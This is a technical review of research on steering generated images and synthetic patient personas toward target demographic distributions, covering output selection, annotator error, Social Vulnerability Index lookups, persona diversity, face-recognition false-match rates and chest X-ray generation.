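Labelling errors make some targets impossible to reach. Even if the software returned only pictures labelled as women, 69% of them would show women, so it could not meet a target of 75%. A more accurate annotator would raise this limit. When a target can't be met, Jiang and colleagues suggest aiming for the closest mix that the labels allow.

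The correction also brings back a difficulty that the collector algorithm avoided, because the confusion matrix depends on the true source rates as well as on the annotator. If the generator drew equal numbers of men and women, 90% of the pictures labelled as women would show women, instead of 69%. A matrix measured on one prompt or model may therefore be wrong for another.

To measure it for these particular pictures, the user needs people to check a sample of the pictures under each label. If they checked 200 pictures labelled as women in this example, the estimate of 69% would have a margin of error of about 6 points. An error that large would put the final share of women about 4 or 5 points above or below 50%.

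## Prompts and selection compared on headshots and group photographs

Output selection is worth its extra calls only if prompts leave an error to correct. Jiang and colleagues measured that error, and the extra calls needed to remove it, on Flux-2-dev, Qwen-Image-2512 and HiDream-O1-Image, three image models with openly published weights. They sent their prompts through a hosting company and used only the finished pictures, as a customer of a closed model would have to.

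For each combination of task, model and prompt type, they generated 1,000 pictures and had GPT-5.5 label them. They then simulated selection, with each simulated call drawing a picture at random, with replacement, from that pool. The algorithms returned 50 pictures per run.

### Headshots of medical workers

The first task was a professional headshot of a person working in medicine or healthcare. The target gave equal shares to 16 groups, formed from two genders, two ages (young and old) and four racial or ethnic categories (white, Black, Asian and Hispanic/Latino). The neutral prompt mentioned none of these. The sampling instruction listed them and told the model to "internally choose exactly one demographic category uniformly at random". Each attribute-specific prompt named one group, such as "a young Asian woman". HiDream's pools contained the following groups:

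| Prompt type | Groups found | Who appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3 of 16 | Young white, Black and Hispanic women |
| Sampling instruction | 5 of 16 | Young Black and Hispanic women, and older Black, Asian and Hispanic women |
| Attribute-specific | 16 of 16 | Every group |

The first two prompts produced no men in 2,000 pictures. The sampling instruction made older women appear and white women disappear, but HiDream was clearly not drawing fairly. With fair draws, the chance that a given group would be missing from 1,000 pictures is about one in 10^28. The 11 missing groups had a combined target share of 69%, so the total variation distance from the target was at least 0.69. HiDream's pictures are direct evidence that an image model can fail at random choice, as language models' failures had suggested.

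Selection could not have corrected the demographics of either of these pools. If HiDream generated an older white man only once in 333 pictures, the group would be missing from about 5% of pools of 1,000 pictures. Exact matching would then take at least 21 calls per returned picture, and more if the group were even rarer.

Attribute-specific prompts worked far better. HiDream's compliance rate was 0.974, which limits the total variation distance to 0.026 if the requests follow the target exactly. With a budget of 500 calls for 50 pictures, selection then brought the KL divergence below 0.00015 on all three models. It took about 3.1 calls per returned picture on Qwen and HiDream, and 5.1 on Flux. The version of selection that stops at a tolerance did about equally well with the same number of calls.

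HiDream's mistakes explain little of its 3.1 calls per picture. If it had followed every prompt, so that each group made up one-sixteenth of its pictures, the exact collector would still have needed roughly 2.7 calls per picture. The collector has to fill a random list of 50 groups. One group usually appears on that list six or seven times, and the collector needs extra calls to get enough pictures of it.

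Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that selection adds nothing if a model follows every prompt. HiDream nearly does so for headshots, where selection triples the number of calls to remove an error of at most 2.6 percentage points in total variation distance. That may be worthwhile for a carefully balanced test set, but is hard to justify for pictures on a website.

### Pictures requested as Hispanic or Latino

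Flux needed more calls because of one category, Hispanic/Latino. GPT-5.5 labelled 46.9% of the pictures Flux made from prompts for that category as Asian, and smaller numbers as Black or white. The share labelled Asian was 22.4% for Qwen and 12.7% for HiDream. Gender and age caused almost no mismatches for any model.

If a quarter of Flux's prompts were for Hispanic people and the other prompts produced the intended groups, about 37% of the images would be labeled Asian and at most 13% Hispanic, instead of 25% each. The total variation distance from the target would be at least 0.12, so selection had a substantial error to correct.

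The two figures for HiDream are hard to reconcile. If a quarter of its 1,000 prompts were for Hispanic people, a 12.7% mismatch rate among them would mean about 32 mismatched pictures. But a compliance rate of 0.974 allows only 26 mismatches of any kind. Both figures could be right only if the pool had fewer than about 205 Hispanic prompts, which would be very unlikely if the researchers drew the groups with equal odds.

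The differences between models suggest that the generators are partly at fault. The annotator and its instructions were the same for every model, but the share labelled Asian was almost four times as high for Flux as for HiDream. An annotator that could not recognise Hispanic people at all would have failed on HiDream's pictures too. Clemmer and colleagues, who inspected pictures by eye, also found that an older Stable Diffusion model followed prompts for Hispanic people less often than prompts for other groups.

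The annotator, GPT-5.5, may have added errors because it had to assign each face to one of the four categories, choosing the closest if the face was ambiguous. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier studies to defend using a vision-language model, but report no human labels for their own pictures. In one of those studies, which used photographs of celebrities, a model's labels agreed with the original human labels 79.5% of the time, or 89.1% after the researchers had the disputed cases relabelled.

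Other annotators also have trouble with the Hispanic category. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* compared labels from Gemini 2.5 Flash with those of two members of the research team on 300 generated pictures. Agreement among the three on the Hispanic category was only 0.463 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Of the disagreements about this category, 59% involved the white category and 33% the Asian one. The two people also disagreed with each other. Gemini called more pictures Hispanic than either person did, whereas GPT-5.5, if it was wrong about Flux, called too few pictures Hispanic. An error rate measured for one annotator therefore can't be used to correct another's labels.

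Tests on real photographs suggest one possible reason for the "Asian" labels. In *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026), several vision-language models tended to mislabel Latino faces as white or Indian. In one setting, one model got every Latino face wrong, labeling 35% Indian and 26% white. GPT-5.5's four categories did not include Indian, so if it saw a face as Indian, it would probably have picked "Asian". The models in that test were much smaller than GPT-5.5, so this explanation for the Flux pictures is still a guess.

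The racial categories are also a problem. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, asked 19 people to judge the race of faces. The participants recognised white, Black and Asian faces with 89% to 97% accuracy, but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces with one another. These three groups also overlapped in the FairFace classifier's numerical representations. Wei and colleagues concluded that the difficulty comes from judging these groups by sight, and merged them into a category called "Others". This makes the labels more reliable, but an auditor who uses the merged category can't check whether a set of images meets a target for Hispanic people.

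Hispanic people also vary widely in appearance, so Luo and colleagues left the category out of their labels. A picture of a Peruvian doctor with Japanese ancestors would satisfy the prompt but count as a failure. The compliance rate for this category therefore has no firm ground truth.

The effect of selection depends greatly on which explanation is right. If Flux had followed every prompt and GPT-5.5 had mislabelled 46.9% of the Hispanic people as Asian, the pictures would have matched the target before selection, with 25% in each category. Selecting equal numbers by label would have changed this to 33% Hispanic and 17% Asian, while the reported KL divergence would still have been close to zero. To find out whether this happened, people could label a sample of Flux's pictures without seeing the prompts, and could give a picture more than one label.

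### Photographs of three people

The second task was a candid photograph of exactly three adults in a medical setting. The target gave equal shares to eight compositions. Each had one white person, one Black person, and a third person who was either Hispanic or Asian. Each also had either two women and one man or the reverse, and either three young adults or two young adults and one older adult.

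GPT-5.5 counted the people in the foreground and labelled each of them. Unlike in the headshot task, a picture could fall outside the target set, for example by showing four people or two white people.

With the sampling instruction, only 2.8% of HiDream's pictures fell within the target set, so finding a usable picture took 36 calls on average. Two of the eight compositions never appeared. Attribute-specific prompts raised the usable share to 62.4% and produced all eight compositions, but only 21.9% of all pictures showed the composition requested. Among the usable pictures, 35% matched their prompts, compared with about 12.5% if the requested composition had made no difference. The request therefore had some influence on the composition, but less than desired.

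Labelling errors may account for part of the shortfall. GPT-5.5 labels the gender, race and age of each of three people, and a picture counts as compliant only if the totals from these nine labels are right. If each label were right 95% of the time, independently, all nine would be right for only 63% of pictures.

The prompts may also have made the task harder than necessary. They gave separate totals for gender, race and age, such as two women and one man, but did not specify which traits belonged to the same person, so HiDream had to combine the totals into three people. A prompt for "an older Asian woman, a young Black man and a young white woman" would remove that step, though attributes might spread from one person to another, as OpenAI found with the musicians in DALL·E 3's pictures. Jiang and colleagues did not test this kind of prompt.

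Selection helped much more here than with the headshots. In 405 of HiDream's 1,000 pictures, the composition was one of the eight but not the one requested, so the software could still use them. With a limit of 1,000 calls for 50 pictures, selection reached a KL divergence of 0.00036 and took 11.85 calls per returned picture. This figure leaves out runs that did not yield 50 usable pictures, but such runs are extremely rare with a limit that high. Even with 100 calls, they would happen only about 0.4% of the time.

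Twelve calls were needed because some compositions were rare. If all eight compositions had been equally common among the usable pictures, the minimum would have been 1.6 calls per returned picture.

The problem was worse on Qwen, where one composition appeared once in 1,000 pictures. At that rate, exact matching with a target share of one-eighth takes at least 125 calls per returned picture, or 6,250 for a set of 50. Because the estimate rests on a single occurrence, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 180 to 1 in 40,000, which would put the minimum between 22 and about 5,000 calls per returned picture.

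### Retrying the prompt

The algorithms that Jiang and colleagues tested use the same mix of prompts throughout. When the software needs an older Hispanic man, 15 of every 16 prompts are still for other groups. A simpler method would be to draw the list of groups at random, prompt for the first group until the annotator finds it in a picture, and then move on to the next. The result would match the target exactly according to the annotator's labels, as it does with the exact collector.

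If $q_i$ is the target share of group $i$ and $c_i$ its compliance rate, this method takes on average

$$\sum_i \frac{q_i}{c_i}$$

calls per returned picture. The published figures allow rough estimates of the cost:

| Task | Selection from a fixed mix of prompts | Retrying the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| HiDream headshots | 3.1 | At least 1.03 |
| Flux headshots | 5.1 | About 1.25 |
| HiDream groups of three | 11.9 | At least 4.6 |
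| Qwen groups of three | At least 125 | At least 16 |

The HiDream estimates are minimums because they assume that every group has the same compliance rate, and uneven rates would make the true figures higher. The Flux estimate assumes that half of the Hispanic prompts and all of the other prompts succeed. The Qwen estimate assumes that the one picture of the rare composition came from a prompt that requested it, and covers only the calls for that composition.

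The optimality proofs by Jiang and colleagues cover only methods that draw every picture from the same source, so a method that changes the next prompt might do better. Selection from a fixed source is still useful when nobody can write a prompt that reliably produces the desired group, or when the pictures already exist. Bonna and colleagues' running count is a step towards the retrying method, although the image model's output determines which of the groups still needed appears next.

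### Weaknesses in the design

GPT-5.5's labels determined both which pictures the software selected and how well the result scored against the target, so the score cannot reveal labelling errors. A second annotator could have checked the returned pictures, ideally with some human labels as well. *EmergencyBias* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took more care with a similar task. It had GPT-5.5 and two other vision-language models vote on each label, and compared the results with labels from four people on 400 pictures. Average agreement was 88.2%, though this figure covers what the people in the pictures were doing, not their demographics.

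The near-zero KL divergences are also weaker evidence than they seem. The algorithms are mathematically proven to be accurate when labels are correct and source rates are constant, and drawing from a fixed pool guarantees constant rates. The experiment's new information comes from the pools, which show what each prompt produces and therefore how many calls selection needs. Drawing repeatedly from the same 1,000 pictures can't make the estimated rates more precise.

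Reusing pictures also hides a practical problem. Qwen's pool contained one picture of its rarest composition, but a set of 50 with equal shares of each composition needs about six. The simulation would use copies of the same picture, but a real user would have to generate new ones.

Jiang and colleagues tested their own algorithms against prompts they had written. They tried one wording of the sampling instruction for each task, and both tasks were about medicine. A better instruction might have covered more than five groups, although the attempts to reword such requests for language models give little reason to expect a large improvement. The researchers published their prompts in full, so others can repeat the test with different ones.

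The image experiments also left out closed models such as GPT Image and Gemini. Using only two age categories may have inflated the compliance rate. A middle-aged doctor has to count as either young or old, and prompts for narrower age bands would probably fail more often.

### Other measurements of compliance

Independent tests support the finding that recent models usually draw the requested gender. Wei and colleagues gave eight models, including an earlier version of Qwen-Image, prompts that specified gender, race and age, and labelled the faces with FairFace. For each of the six emotions they added to the prompts, at least 97% of faces matched the requested gender. Confusion between Asian and white faces was 2% or less. Most age errors were between neighbouring age bands.

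That test was meant to check the classifier, so Wei and colleagues treated the prompt as the correct answer. Jiang and colleagues treated the label as correct and used it to judge the generator. Both used the same calculation, which measures how often prompt and label agree but doesn't show which one is wrong when they disagree.

*Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested three image editors, including FLUX.2-dev and a Qwen model, on 84 real portrait photographs. The instructions, such as to show the person as a senior executive, did not mention race, but the person's apparent race changed in 14% of the edited portraits of Indian people, compared with 1% of those of white people.

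Seo and colleagues then added a description of the person's skin tone, facial structure and other features to the instructions for FLUX.2-dev. On a five-point scale of racial change, this lowered the average score by 1.08 points for Latino people and 1.48 for Black people, but by only 0.06 for white people, whose appearance had changed little to begin with. The editor's average score for carrying out the requested edits also fell, by 0.43 points out of five. A more detailed prompt can therefore improve one part of a picture and worsen another, and a compliance rate for demographics alone would not show the decline.

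The same study suggests that vision-language models can overestimate how well an image model has followed instructions. The vision-language models rated the success of FLUX.2-dev's edits at 4.63 out of five on average, while people rated it at 3.86. But their average ratings for racial change were close (1.62 and 1.52), so these results don't show that GPT-5.5 was too generous in judging demographics.

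Tang and colleagues tested Qwen-Image-2512 itself on emergency scenes, such as a fall on a subway platform. When the prompt specified no demographics, it was the most skewed of seven models. Its gender score corresponds to a split of about 95% to 5% between men and women, averaged over the person in danger and the nearest bystander. The researchers also used prompts that specified gender, age or skin tone, but did not report how often the pictures matched them. None of these studies measured how often Flux-2-dev, Qwen-Image-2512 or HiDream-O1-Image produces a Hispanic person on request, so the evidence for the largest failure in the headshot test still comes from GPT-5.5's labels.

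## Patient personas and social vulnerability

Developers of health chatbots test them on invented patients, called personas. If most of the personas live in similar places, the test can miss problems that patients elsewhere would have. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write personas, each with an age band, a care setting, a city, a state, a US ZIP code and a message to the chatbot. They aimed for an equal share of personas from each quarter of a national ranking of areas by social vulnerability.

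### An attribute that must be looked up

The Social Vulnerability Index (SVI) is a ranking that two US public health agencies, CDC and ATSDR, publish to help officials find the communities most likely to need support in a disaster. It combines 16 census figures for each area, including poverty, unemployment, housing costs, disability, lack of a vehicle and the share of residents from racial or ethnic minorities. The agencies rank every area on each figure from 0 to 1, add up its 16 ranks, and rank the areas by their totals. According to the agencies' *SVI Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, a final score of 0.85 means that 85% of areas are less vulnerable.

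The attribute in this experiment is the quartile of that final ranking, from the first (least vulnerable) to the fourth (most vulnerable). The persona's text doesn't state the quartile. Utica, Kansas, scores 0.112 and Algodones, New Mexico, scores 0.890. Nobody could work out either score from the address, because each depends on the figures for every other area in the country. The scores also change between editions of the index, and CDC/ATSDR warn against comparing them across years.

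Software can find the quartile by looking up the ZIP code in the agencies' data file. This is much more dependable than having a model judge faces, since the lookup gives the same answer every time. But the file covers census areas that only approximate ZIP codes, and some ZIP codes for post office boxes or military bases have no matching area. The quartile also describes the area rather than the patient, and a wealthy patient can live in a vulnerable area.

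### Direct requests for a quartile

For each attribute-specific prompt, software picked a quartile at random, and the prompt called for a ZIP code in a place with an index score in that range, such as 0 to 0.25. All 1,000 personas had a ZIP code that appeared in the file, but the compliance rate was only 0.356. Picking ZIP areas at random from the file would have given a rate of 0.25.

Of the 644 misses, 99.5% were in a more vulnerable quartile than the one requested. Most misses (84%) were off by one quartile, and the other 16% were off by two.

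Compliance was well below the average for most of the requests. A request for the fourth quartile can't produce an area from a higher quartile, so at most about three of those requests failed. If each quartile received about 250 requests, the fourth accounts for nearly 250 of the 356 successes. Compliance for the other three quartiles was then only about 15%, which is worse than picking areas at random.

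Jiang and colleagues don't explain the upward bias. The phrase "Social Vulnerability Index" in the prompt may have led GPT-5.5 to choose places known for poverty, even when the requested range was low. The model also often reused cities. On average, the five most common cities accounted for 39% of the personas in a set of 50, compared with 10% if every persona had lived in a different city.

Other evidence suggests that language models are generally poor at judging how vulnerable an area is. *Can LLMs Help Allocate Public Health Resources?* (2025) tested whether several models could identify the neighbourhoods that most needed childhood lead testing. The best, ChatGPT 5 in Deep Research mode, had an accuracy of 0.66. The models often overlooked the most vulnerable neighbourhoods, such as West Englewood in Chicago, which is the opposite of GPT-5.5's error. A user therefore can't correct for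 the error by always requesting a lower quartile.

### Drawing a county first

In the second method, software drew a US county and prompted GPT-5.5 for a patient living in or near it, with a plausible city and a valid ZIP code. The prompt didn't mention vulnerability or a quartile. Software then used the ZIP code to look up each persona's quartile, but 18 of the 1,000 personas had a ZIP code with no match in the file.

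Jiang and colleagues then simulated output selection on both pools, returning 50 personas at a time:

| | Direct request for a quartile | County drawn first |
|---|---|---|
| Calls per persona, exact match | 21.4 | 1.74 |
| Calls per persona, KL divergence of roughly 0.05 | About 12 | 1.02 |
| Personas in areas with high housing-cost burden, no selection | 60% | 32% |
| The same, with selection | 35% to 41% | 27% to 30% |
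| Personas in the five most common cities, no selection | 39% | 16% |
| The same, with an exact match | 42% | 15% |

Selection contributed almost nothing, since a set of 50 personas took only 51 calls, or 1.02 per persona. Supplying a county had already spread the personas across the index's quartiles. The index ranks places against one another, so places drawn from all over the country tend to fall in all four. GPT-5.5 only had to name a town and ZIP code near a given county, which is much easier than estimating a national ranking.

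The direct requests needed many calls because personas from the first quartile were so rare. The number of calls needed for an exact match implies that only about 12 of the 1,000 personas came from that quartile. Even at 12 calls per persona, a set of 50 would contain about 7 first-quartile personas on average, while the target is 12.5.

The choice of target also favored the county method, because a random draw of areas produces equal quartiles by definition. If a developer wanted 70% of the personas to come from the fourth quartile, and the counties supplied 25%, selection would take at least 2.8 calls per persona. Equal quartiles of areas also don't contain equal shares of the population, because some ZIP areas have far more residents than others.

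Jiang and colleagues did not test a simpler method. Software could pick a quartile, draw a ZIP code from that part of the agencies' file, and give GPT-5.5 the ZIP code and the town's name. The model would only have to copy the address, so almost every persona should match, whatever the target. Drawing a county and then selecting is more useful when no such file exists, for example when the attribute depends on something the model writes in the patient's message.

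### Features that change along with the target

Selecting for the quartile also changed features that weren't part of the target. After direct requests, 60% of the personas lived in areas with a high housing-cost burden (above the 75th national percentile). Selection reduced this to between 35% and 41%. Housing-cost burden is one of the 16 figures in the index, so it's unsurprising that it changed when selection removed many of the personas who lived in vulnerable areas.

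A random draw of areas would put 25% of personas above that percentile. The share of directly requested personas stayed well above 25% even after selection, which suggests that GPT-5.5 tended to pick expensive places within each quartile, a skew that selection doesn't correct. The county method came closer, with 27% of personas above the percentile when using an exact match.

Selection didn't reduce the concentration in a few cities, and an exact match raised it slightly, from 39% to 42%. Part of that rise may have come from the simulation often using the same persona more than once, because it had to fill 12 or 13 places in each set from a pool with only about 12 first-quartile personas.

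For testing a chatbot, the patients' messages matter more than their ZIP codes, and the experiment did not measure whether the messages differed between quartiles. In the county method, GPT-5.5 wasn't told the quartile. A patient in Algodones, where 37.4% of residents have incomes below 150% of the poverty line, might write the same message as a patient in a wealthy suburb. The personas could then match the target exactly without testing how the chatbot handles a patient who can't afford treatment or can't get to a clinic.

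### Drawing whole profiles from official statistics

The chip company NVIDIA uses outside data on a much larger scale in Nemotron-Personas, a collection of synthetic people for several countries. According to *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), the US version starts with a statistical model built from census tables and data on names. A language model then writes an intermediate profile and, in a second call, the finished personas. The distribution of age and sex therefore comes from the statistical model rather than the language model.

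The proportions can be very close to official figures. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, compared a million Korean records from the collection with the April 2026 population register across 204 combinations of sex, age group and province. The total variation distance was 0.0181, whereas a million records drawn at random from the register's proportions would have a distance of about 0.005.

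The result depended on which official figures were used for comparison. The records were only 0.0056 from the 2024 census of Korean nationals, about the distance chance would produce. The register's own proportions had moved by 0.0160 between January 2025 and April 2026, largely because the population was ageing. The records probably matched their source well and then went out of date, although NVIDIA doesn't state which tables it used.

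Song and Hong also tested correcting the data by giving some records more weight than others. Raking, which adjusts the weights for one variable at a time until each variable matches its official total, reduced the distance from 0.0181 to 0.0073. Weighting each of the 204 combinations separately reduced it to zero. The largest weight needed was 1.235, so a user who preferred to select records instead of weighting them would need about 1.24 records for each one kept.

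A statistical model built from outside data preserves only the relationships it includes. *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity* (2026) audited the same Korean collection and found that single variables matched official figures but three combinations did not, including university subject and occupation. NVIDIA acknowledges in its documentation that it treats some variables as independent. The equivalent mistake for a set of patients would be to draw age and illness separately, which could produce too many young people with dementia.

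### Demographics that the model fills in

Without such data, the model has to fill in the demographics itself. Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *The Personality Trap*, gave five language models from 2024 only the answers to a personality questionnaire with 24 yes-or-no questions. For each of 826 sets of answers, a model described a person who might have given them, including age, gender, race, religion, politics, sexual orientation, occupation and location. The researchers repeated this ten times per model, with these average results:

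| Model | Women | Men | Non-binary | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 45% | 29% | 99% |
| GPT-3.5 | 91% | 9% | 0.1% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 9% | 3% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22% | 78% | 0.02% | 99% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Every model received the same answers, so the differences come from the models. GPT-4o had produced the answers while simulating a group of students who were 79% women and about 19 years old on average. The personas had an average age of 28 to 32 and lived mostly in large US cities such as Chicago and New York. GPT-5.5's tendency to reuse a few cities may be a version of the same default.

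Amidei and colleagues altered the questionnaire answers to give the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait associated in the questionnaire with aggression and antisocial behaviour. This raised the share of non-binary personas from 29% to 89% in GPT-4o and from 3% to 97% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers know of no study linking the trait to non-binary identity, and warn that the models may be treating a minority as pathological. A developer who asked for more hostile patients to test a chatbot could get this stereotype without mentioning gender.

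These results support setting the demographics outside the model and naming them in the prompt. Selecting from the model's outputs would be a poor substitute. Llama 3.2 3B produced no women in 8,260 personas, so there would be none to select. About 0.05% of GPT-4o's personas were Black, so building a set that is 10% Black would take about 200 calls for each persona kept.

### Different profiles, similar answers

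Personas given the right attributes may still behave alike. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, wrote 1,144 profiles with 26 attributes each, from age and country to hobbies and medical history. Eight language models played these people while answering a 44-question personality test, judging 131 moral scenarios and introducing themselves. The researchers compared the personality answers with those of 2,058 real people in the United States.

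They first measured how much of the human range the personas covered. For each real person, they checked whether any persona's answers were about as close to that person's as those of their nearest human neighbours. This was true for 80% of people with the best model, Qwen3-4B, and 6% with the worst, MiniMax-M2-Her. But even Qwen3-4B's answers varied in far fewer independent ways than people's did, with an estimated 7.3 dimensions compared with 14.4.

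As Xiao and colleagues increased the number of generated personas from 50 to 1,100, the models' coverage of the human range grew only slowly and stayed well below that of a human sample of the same size.

The models that followed their profiles most closely also exaggerated them. Each profile set a personality trait at low, neutral or high. In every model whose answers closely tracked these levels, the average gap between the low and high groups was more than six standard deviations, whereas psychologists call a gap of two "huge". Some clustering is expected because the profiles had only three levels per trait. However, the answers of Qwen3-32B, which had the largest gap of these models at 13.7 standard deviations, also formed separate clusters when it played the 2,058 real participants.

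The personas often left out some attributes when they introduced themselves. On average, 89% of the introductions mentioned gender and 86% mentioned country, but only 30% mentioned age and 23% social class. These omissions are a particular problem for patient personas meant to reflect social vulnerability, which depends heavily on income and age.

Further training on role-play didn't solve the problem. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to play literary characters covered 16% of the human range, down from 47%, and gave the middle answer to 84% of the personality questions. Xiao and colleagues didn't test any GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so the results may not apply to GPT-5.5.

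Selecting by demographic label can't correct this fault, because the labels already match the target. A user would instead have to annotate the answers or messages and select for variety in them.

### One call for the whole population

Özkan also compared asking a model for the whole distribution of answers in one call with having each persona answer separately. The profiles were built from 2,414 real respondents to the Turkish survey. In each test, 40 personas chose among several reactions to a scenario.

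The separate answers were concentrated on one option. Over 20 tests, the most common answer accounted for an average of 69% of the personas' choices, compared with 36% in the distributions from a single call. The total variation distance between the two methods averaged 0.44. The concentration was greatest when one option seemed the sensible choice, but it also occurred with matters of taste such as food.

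This comparison shows only that the two methods disagree. Özkan also checked both against a past national election, with the respondents' party preferences removed from their profiles. The single call's distance from the official result was 0.051. The separate personas' distance was 0.454, and they gave the largest party 88.0% of the vote instead of 42.6%. But the election took place before the model's training ended, so the model may have reproduced the result from its training data in the single call.

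Adding a life story to each persona made the match to real survey answers worse, increasing the distance from them by 0.10 to 0.11. Adjusting the model's answers afterward worked better. The single-call distributions were too spread out, and narrowing them without changing their average brought the spread down to 1.11 times that of the human answers and reduced the distance by about 0.02.

When software assigns answers from the single-call distribution, as Özkan recommends, the odds of each answer also depend on the persona's profile. The proportions still come from the model unless the user has real data to replace them. The link between profile and answer is also weak. In one test, a relevant change to the prompt moved the average opinion by 1.13 points on a ten-point scale, less than the 1.49 points from an irrelevant change.

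## Synthetic faces and chest X-rays used as data

Personas can have the right demographics and still give much the same answers. Researchers use generated pictures as data, for example to test face-recognition software or to train programs that read X-rays. A set of these pictures can likewise match its target distribution exactly and still give a misleading result, because of how the groups combine or how the model draws the people in each group.

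### Why a quota lowers the false-match rate

Face-recognition software checks whether two pictures show the same person. It converts each face into a list of numbers, calculates how similar the two lists are, and reports a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold. The false-match rate is the share of pairs of different people that the software matches, so it depends on which pairs the test set contains. The software falsely matches people from the same demographic group more often than people from different groups, so a test set with a larger share of same-group pairs will have a higher rate.

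Jiang and colleagues calculated the false match rate for sets of 50 faces, using headshots they had generated with attribute-specific prompts. They drew each picture independently, aiming for equal shares of 16 groups. Nobody can look up the identity of a generated face, so they treated every picture as a different person and counted every match as false.

Fifty pictures form 1,225 pairs. If each picture's group is drawn independently, an average of one pair in 16, or 76.6 pairs, shows two people from the same group. A quota that divides the pictures as evenly as possible gives three pictures to each of 14 groups and four to each of the other two. Three pictures form three pairs and four form six, so the set has 14 × 3 + 2 × 6 = 54 same-group pairs.

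If $s$ is the share of same-group pairs, $a$ the rate at which those pairs match, and $b$ the rate for all other pairs, the false-match rate is

$$s\,a+(1-s)\,b$$

For HiDream's faces, $a$ is 94.662% and $b$ is 0.520%. With independent draws, $s$ is 0.0625, so the rate is 0.0625 × 94.662% + 0.9375 × 0.520% = 6.404%. With the quota, $s$ falls to 54/1,225, or 0.044, and the rate falls to 4.670%.

| Image model | Same-group pairs that match | Other pairs that match | Rate with independent draws | Rate with selection for the joint distribution | Rate with a quota |
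|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux | 3.726% | 0.040% | 0.270% | 0.257% | 0.205% |
| Qwen | 83.019% | 0.449% | 5.610% | 5.295% | 4.089% |
| HiDream | 94.662% | 0.520% | 6.404% | 6.099% | 4.670% |

Selection for the joint distribution used the budget version of the collector, limited to 200 calls. It returned an average of 72.6 same-group pairs over ten batches of HiDream's faces. The difference from 76.6 is small enough to be due to chance.

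The quota's error is easy to correct, however. Jiang and colleagues estimated $a$ and $b$ once from each model's whole pool, so the last three columns differ only in their counts of same-group pairs. An auditor with a quota set could likewise measure the two rates separately and weight them by 1/16 and 15/16. A larger set of 50 pictures from each of the 16 groups would also reduce the error, giving 6.29% for HiDream. The joint distribution therefore matters most when someone calculates a single rate directly from a small set.

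### Sixteen groups with little variety inside them

The choice of image model affected the rate much more than the choice between a quota and independent draws. The quota lowered HiDream's rate by 27%, but HiDream's benchmark rate was about 24 times Flux's with the same face-recognition software, threshold and target.

The likely reason is that HiDream draws nearly the same face for everyone in a group. If two pictures look like one person, the software isn't clearly wrong to match them, and the match counts as false only because every picture is counted as a new person. The 6.404% therefore mainly measures HiDream's lack of variety and is weak evidence of how often the software would confuse real people.

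HiDream followed its demographic prompts more reliably than Flux did, but its faces were less varied. A user who compared only compliance rates would choose HiDream and miss this problem.

Selecting by group can't correct it either, because the software picks at random among the pictures in each group. A user could instead discard any face that matches one already in the set. But only 5.3% of HiDream's same-group pairs don't match, so finding a second distinct face for a group would take at least 19 more pictures of that group on average, and finding a third would probably take more.

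### Chest X-rays of patients missing from the training data

Medical researchers generate images of patients who are rare in their data sets. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections*, trained generators on 62,094 chest X-rays, with only 47 to 92 images for each of the rarest combinations of age, sex and race. Synthetic images could fill such gaps in the data used to train or test diagnostic programs, but a generator trained on the same collection also has few examples of these patients to learn from.

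The comparison model, RoentGen-v2, receives the patient's age, race and sex in its text prompt, followed by a radiologist's description of the findings. CompDiff removes the demographics from the prompt and processes them in a separate network, called a demographic conditioner:

1. The conditioner encodes age as a number, and sex and race as categories, with a separate encoder for each.
2. It combines the three codes to represent the whole patient.
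3. It produces four tokens, which here are lists of numbers that guide image generation. Three represent the individual attributes and the fourth represents their combination.
4. The image generator uses these tokens together with those from the clinical text.

During training, small additional networks predict the demographics from the tokens, and reducing their errors helps the conditioner keep that information. A model that has learned "over 80", "male" and "Asian" from other patients may then be able to combine them for a group missing from its training data.

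To test this, Ibrahim and colleagues withheld 16 combinations from training, eight at a time. They compared generated and real images of the same group using Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far apart two sets of images are in the features that a neural network extracts from them. Lower is better. Averaged over three training runs, CompDiff had the lowest distance in all 16 combinations when the network had learned from medical scans, and in 12 of 16 when it had learned from ordinary photographs. Two radiologists, who didn't know which model had made each image, rated the realism of CompDiff's images at 4.17 out of five on average, compared with 2.36 for RoentGen-v2. (FairDiffusion, a third generator that adjusts how much each group counts in training, scored 4.13.)

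Counting demographics would not have revealed CompDiff's advantage. On the ordinary test set, a classifier recognised the requested race (the category in the patient's record) in 98.0% of RoentGen-v2's images and 94.9% of CompDiff's, a difference that could be due to chance. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that the classifier may partly recognise features such as the hospital's equipment.

### Selecting for image quality

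Output selection can also choose better images within a demographic group. Ibrahim and colleagues used RoentGen-v2 to generate four times as many images as they needed, then used software to keep the best quarter, judged by realism and agreement with the requested demographics. The software compared images only within the same demographic group, so selection could not change the proportions of groups.

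Even with this advantage, RoentGen-v2 beat CompDiff without selection in only 1 of 12 withheld combinations. Across the models tested, selection typically lowered the distance from real images by 13.6%. Generating just twice as many images as needed lowered it by 9.2%. Selecting images using the real ones from the final evaluation would have lowered it by only 17.8%, so better scoring software could not have added much.

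The result may be less one-sided than 1 in 12, because this test used only one trained copy of each model. In the earlier comparison, with three copies, RoentGen-v2 was often closer to CompDiff. If RoentGen-v2's average distances had been 13.6% lower, it would have been ahead in at least three of the 12 combinations.

The test also leaves out the patients for whom the method is most needed. Ibrahim and colleagues excluded four of the rarest combinations because each had fewer than 120 images, too few for a stable comparison. Small samples inflate the distance. With the same model and patients, it was 12% higher with 150 images, and 25% higher with 60, than with 600.

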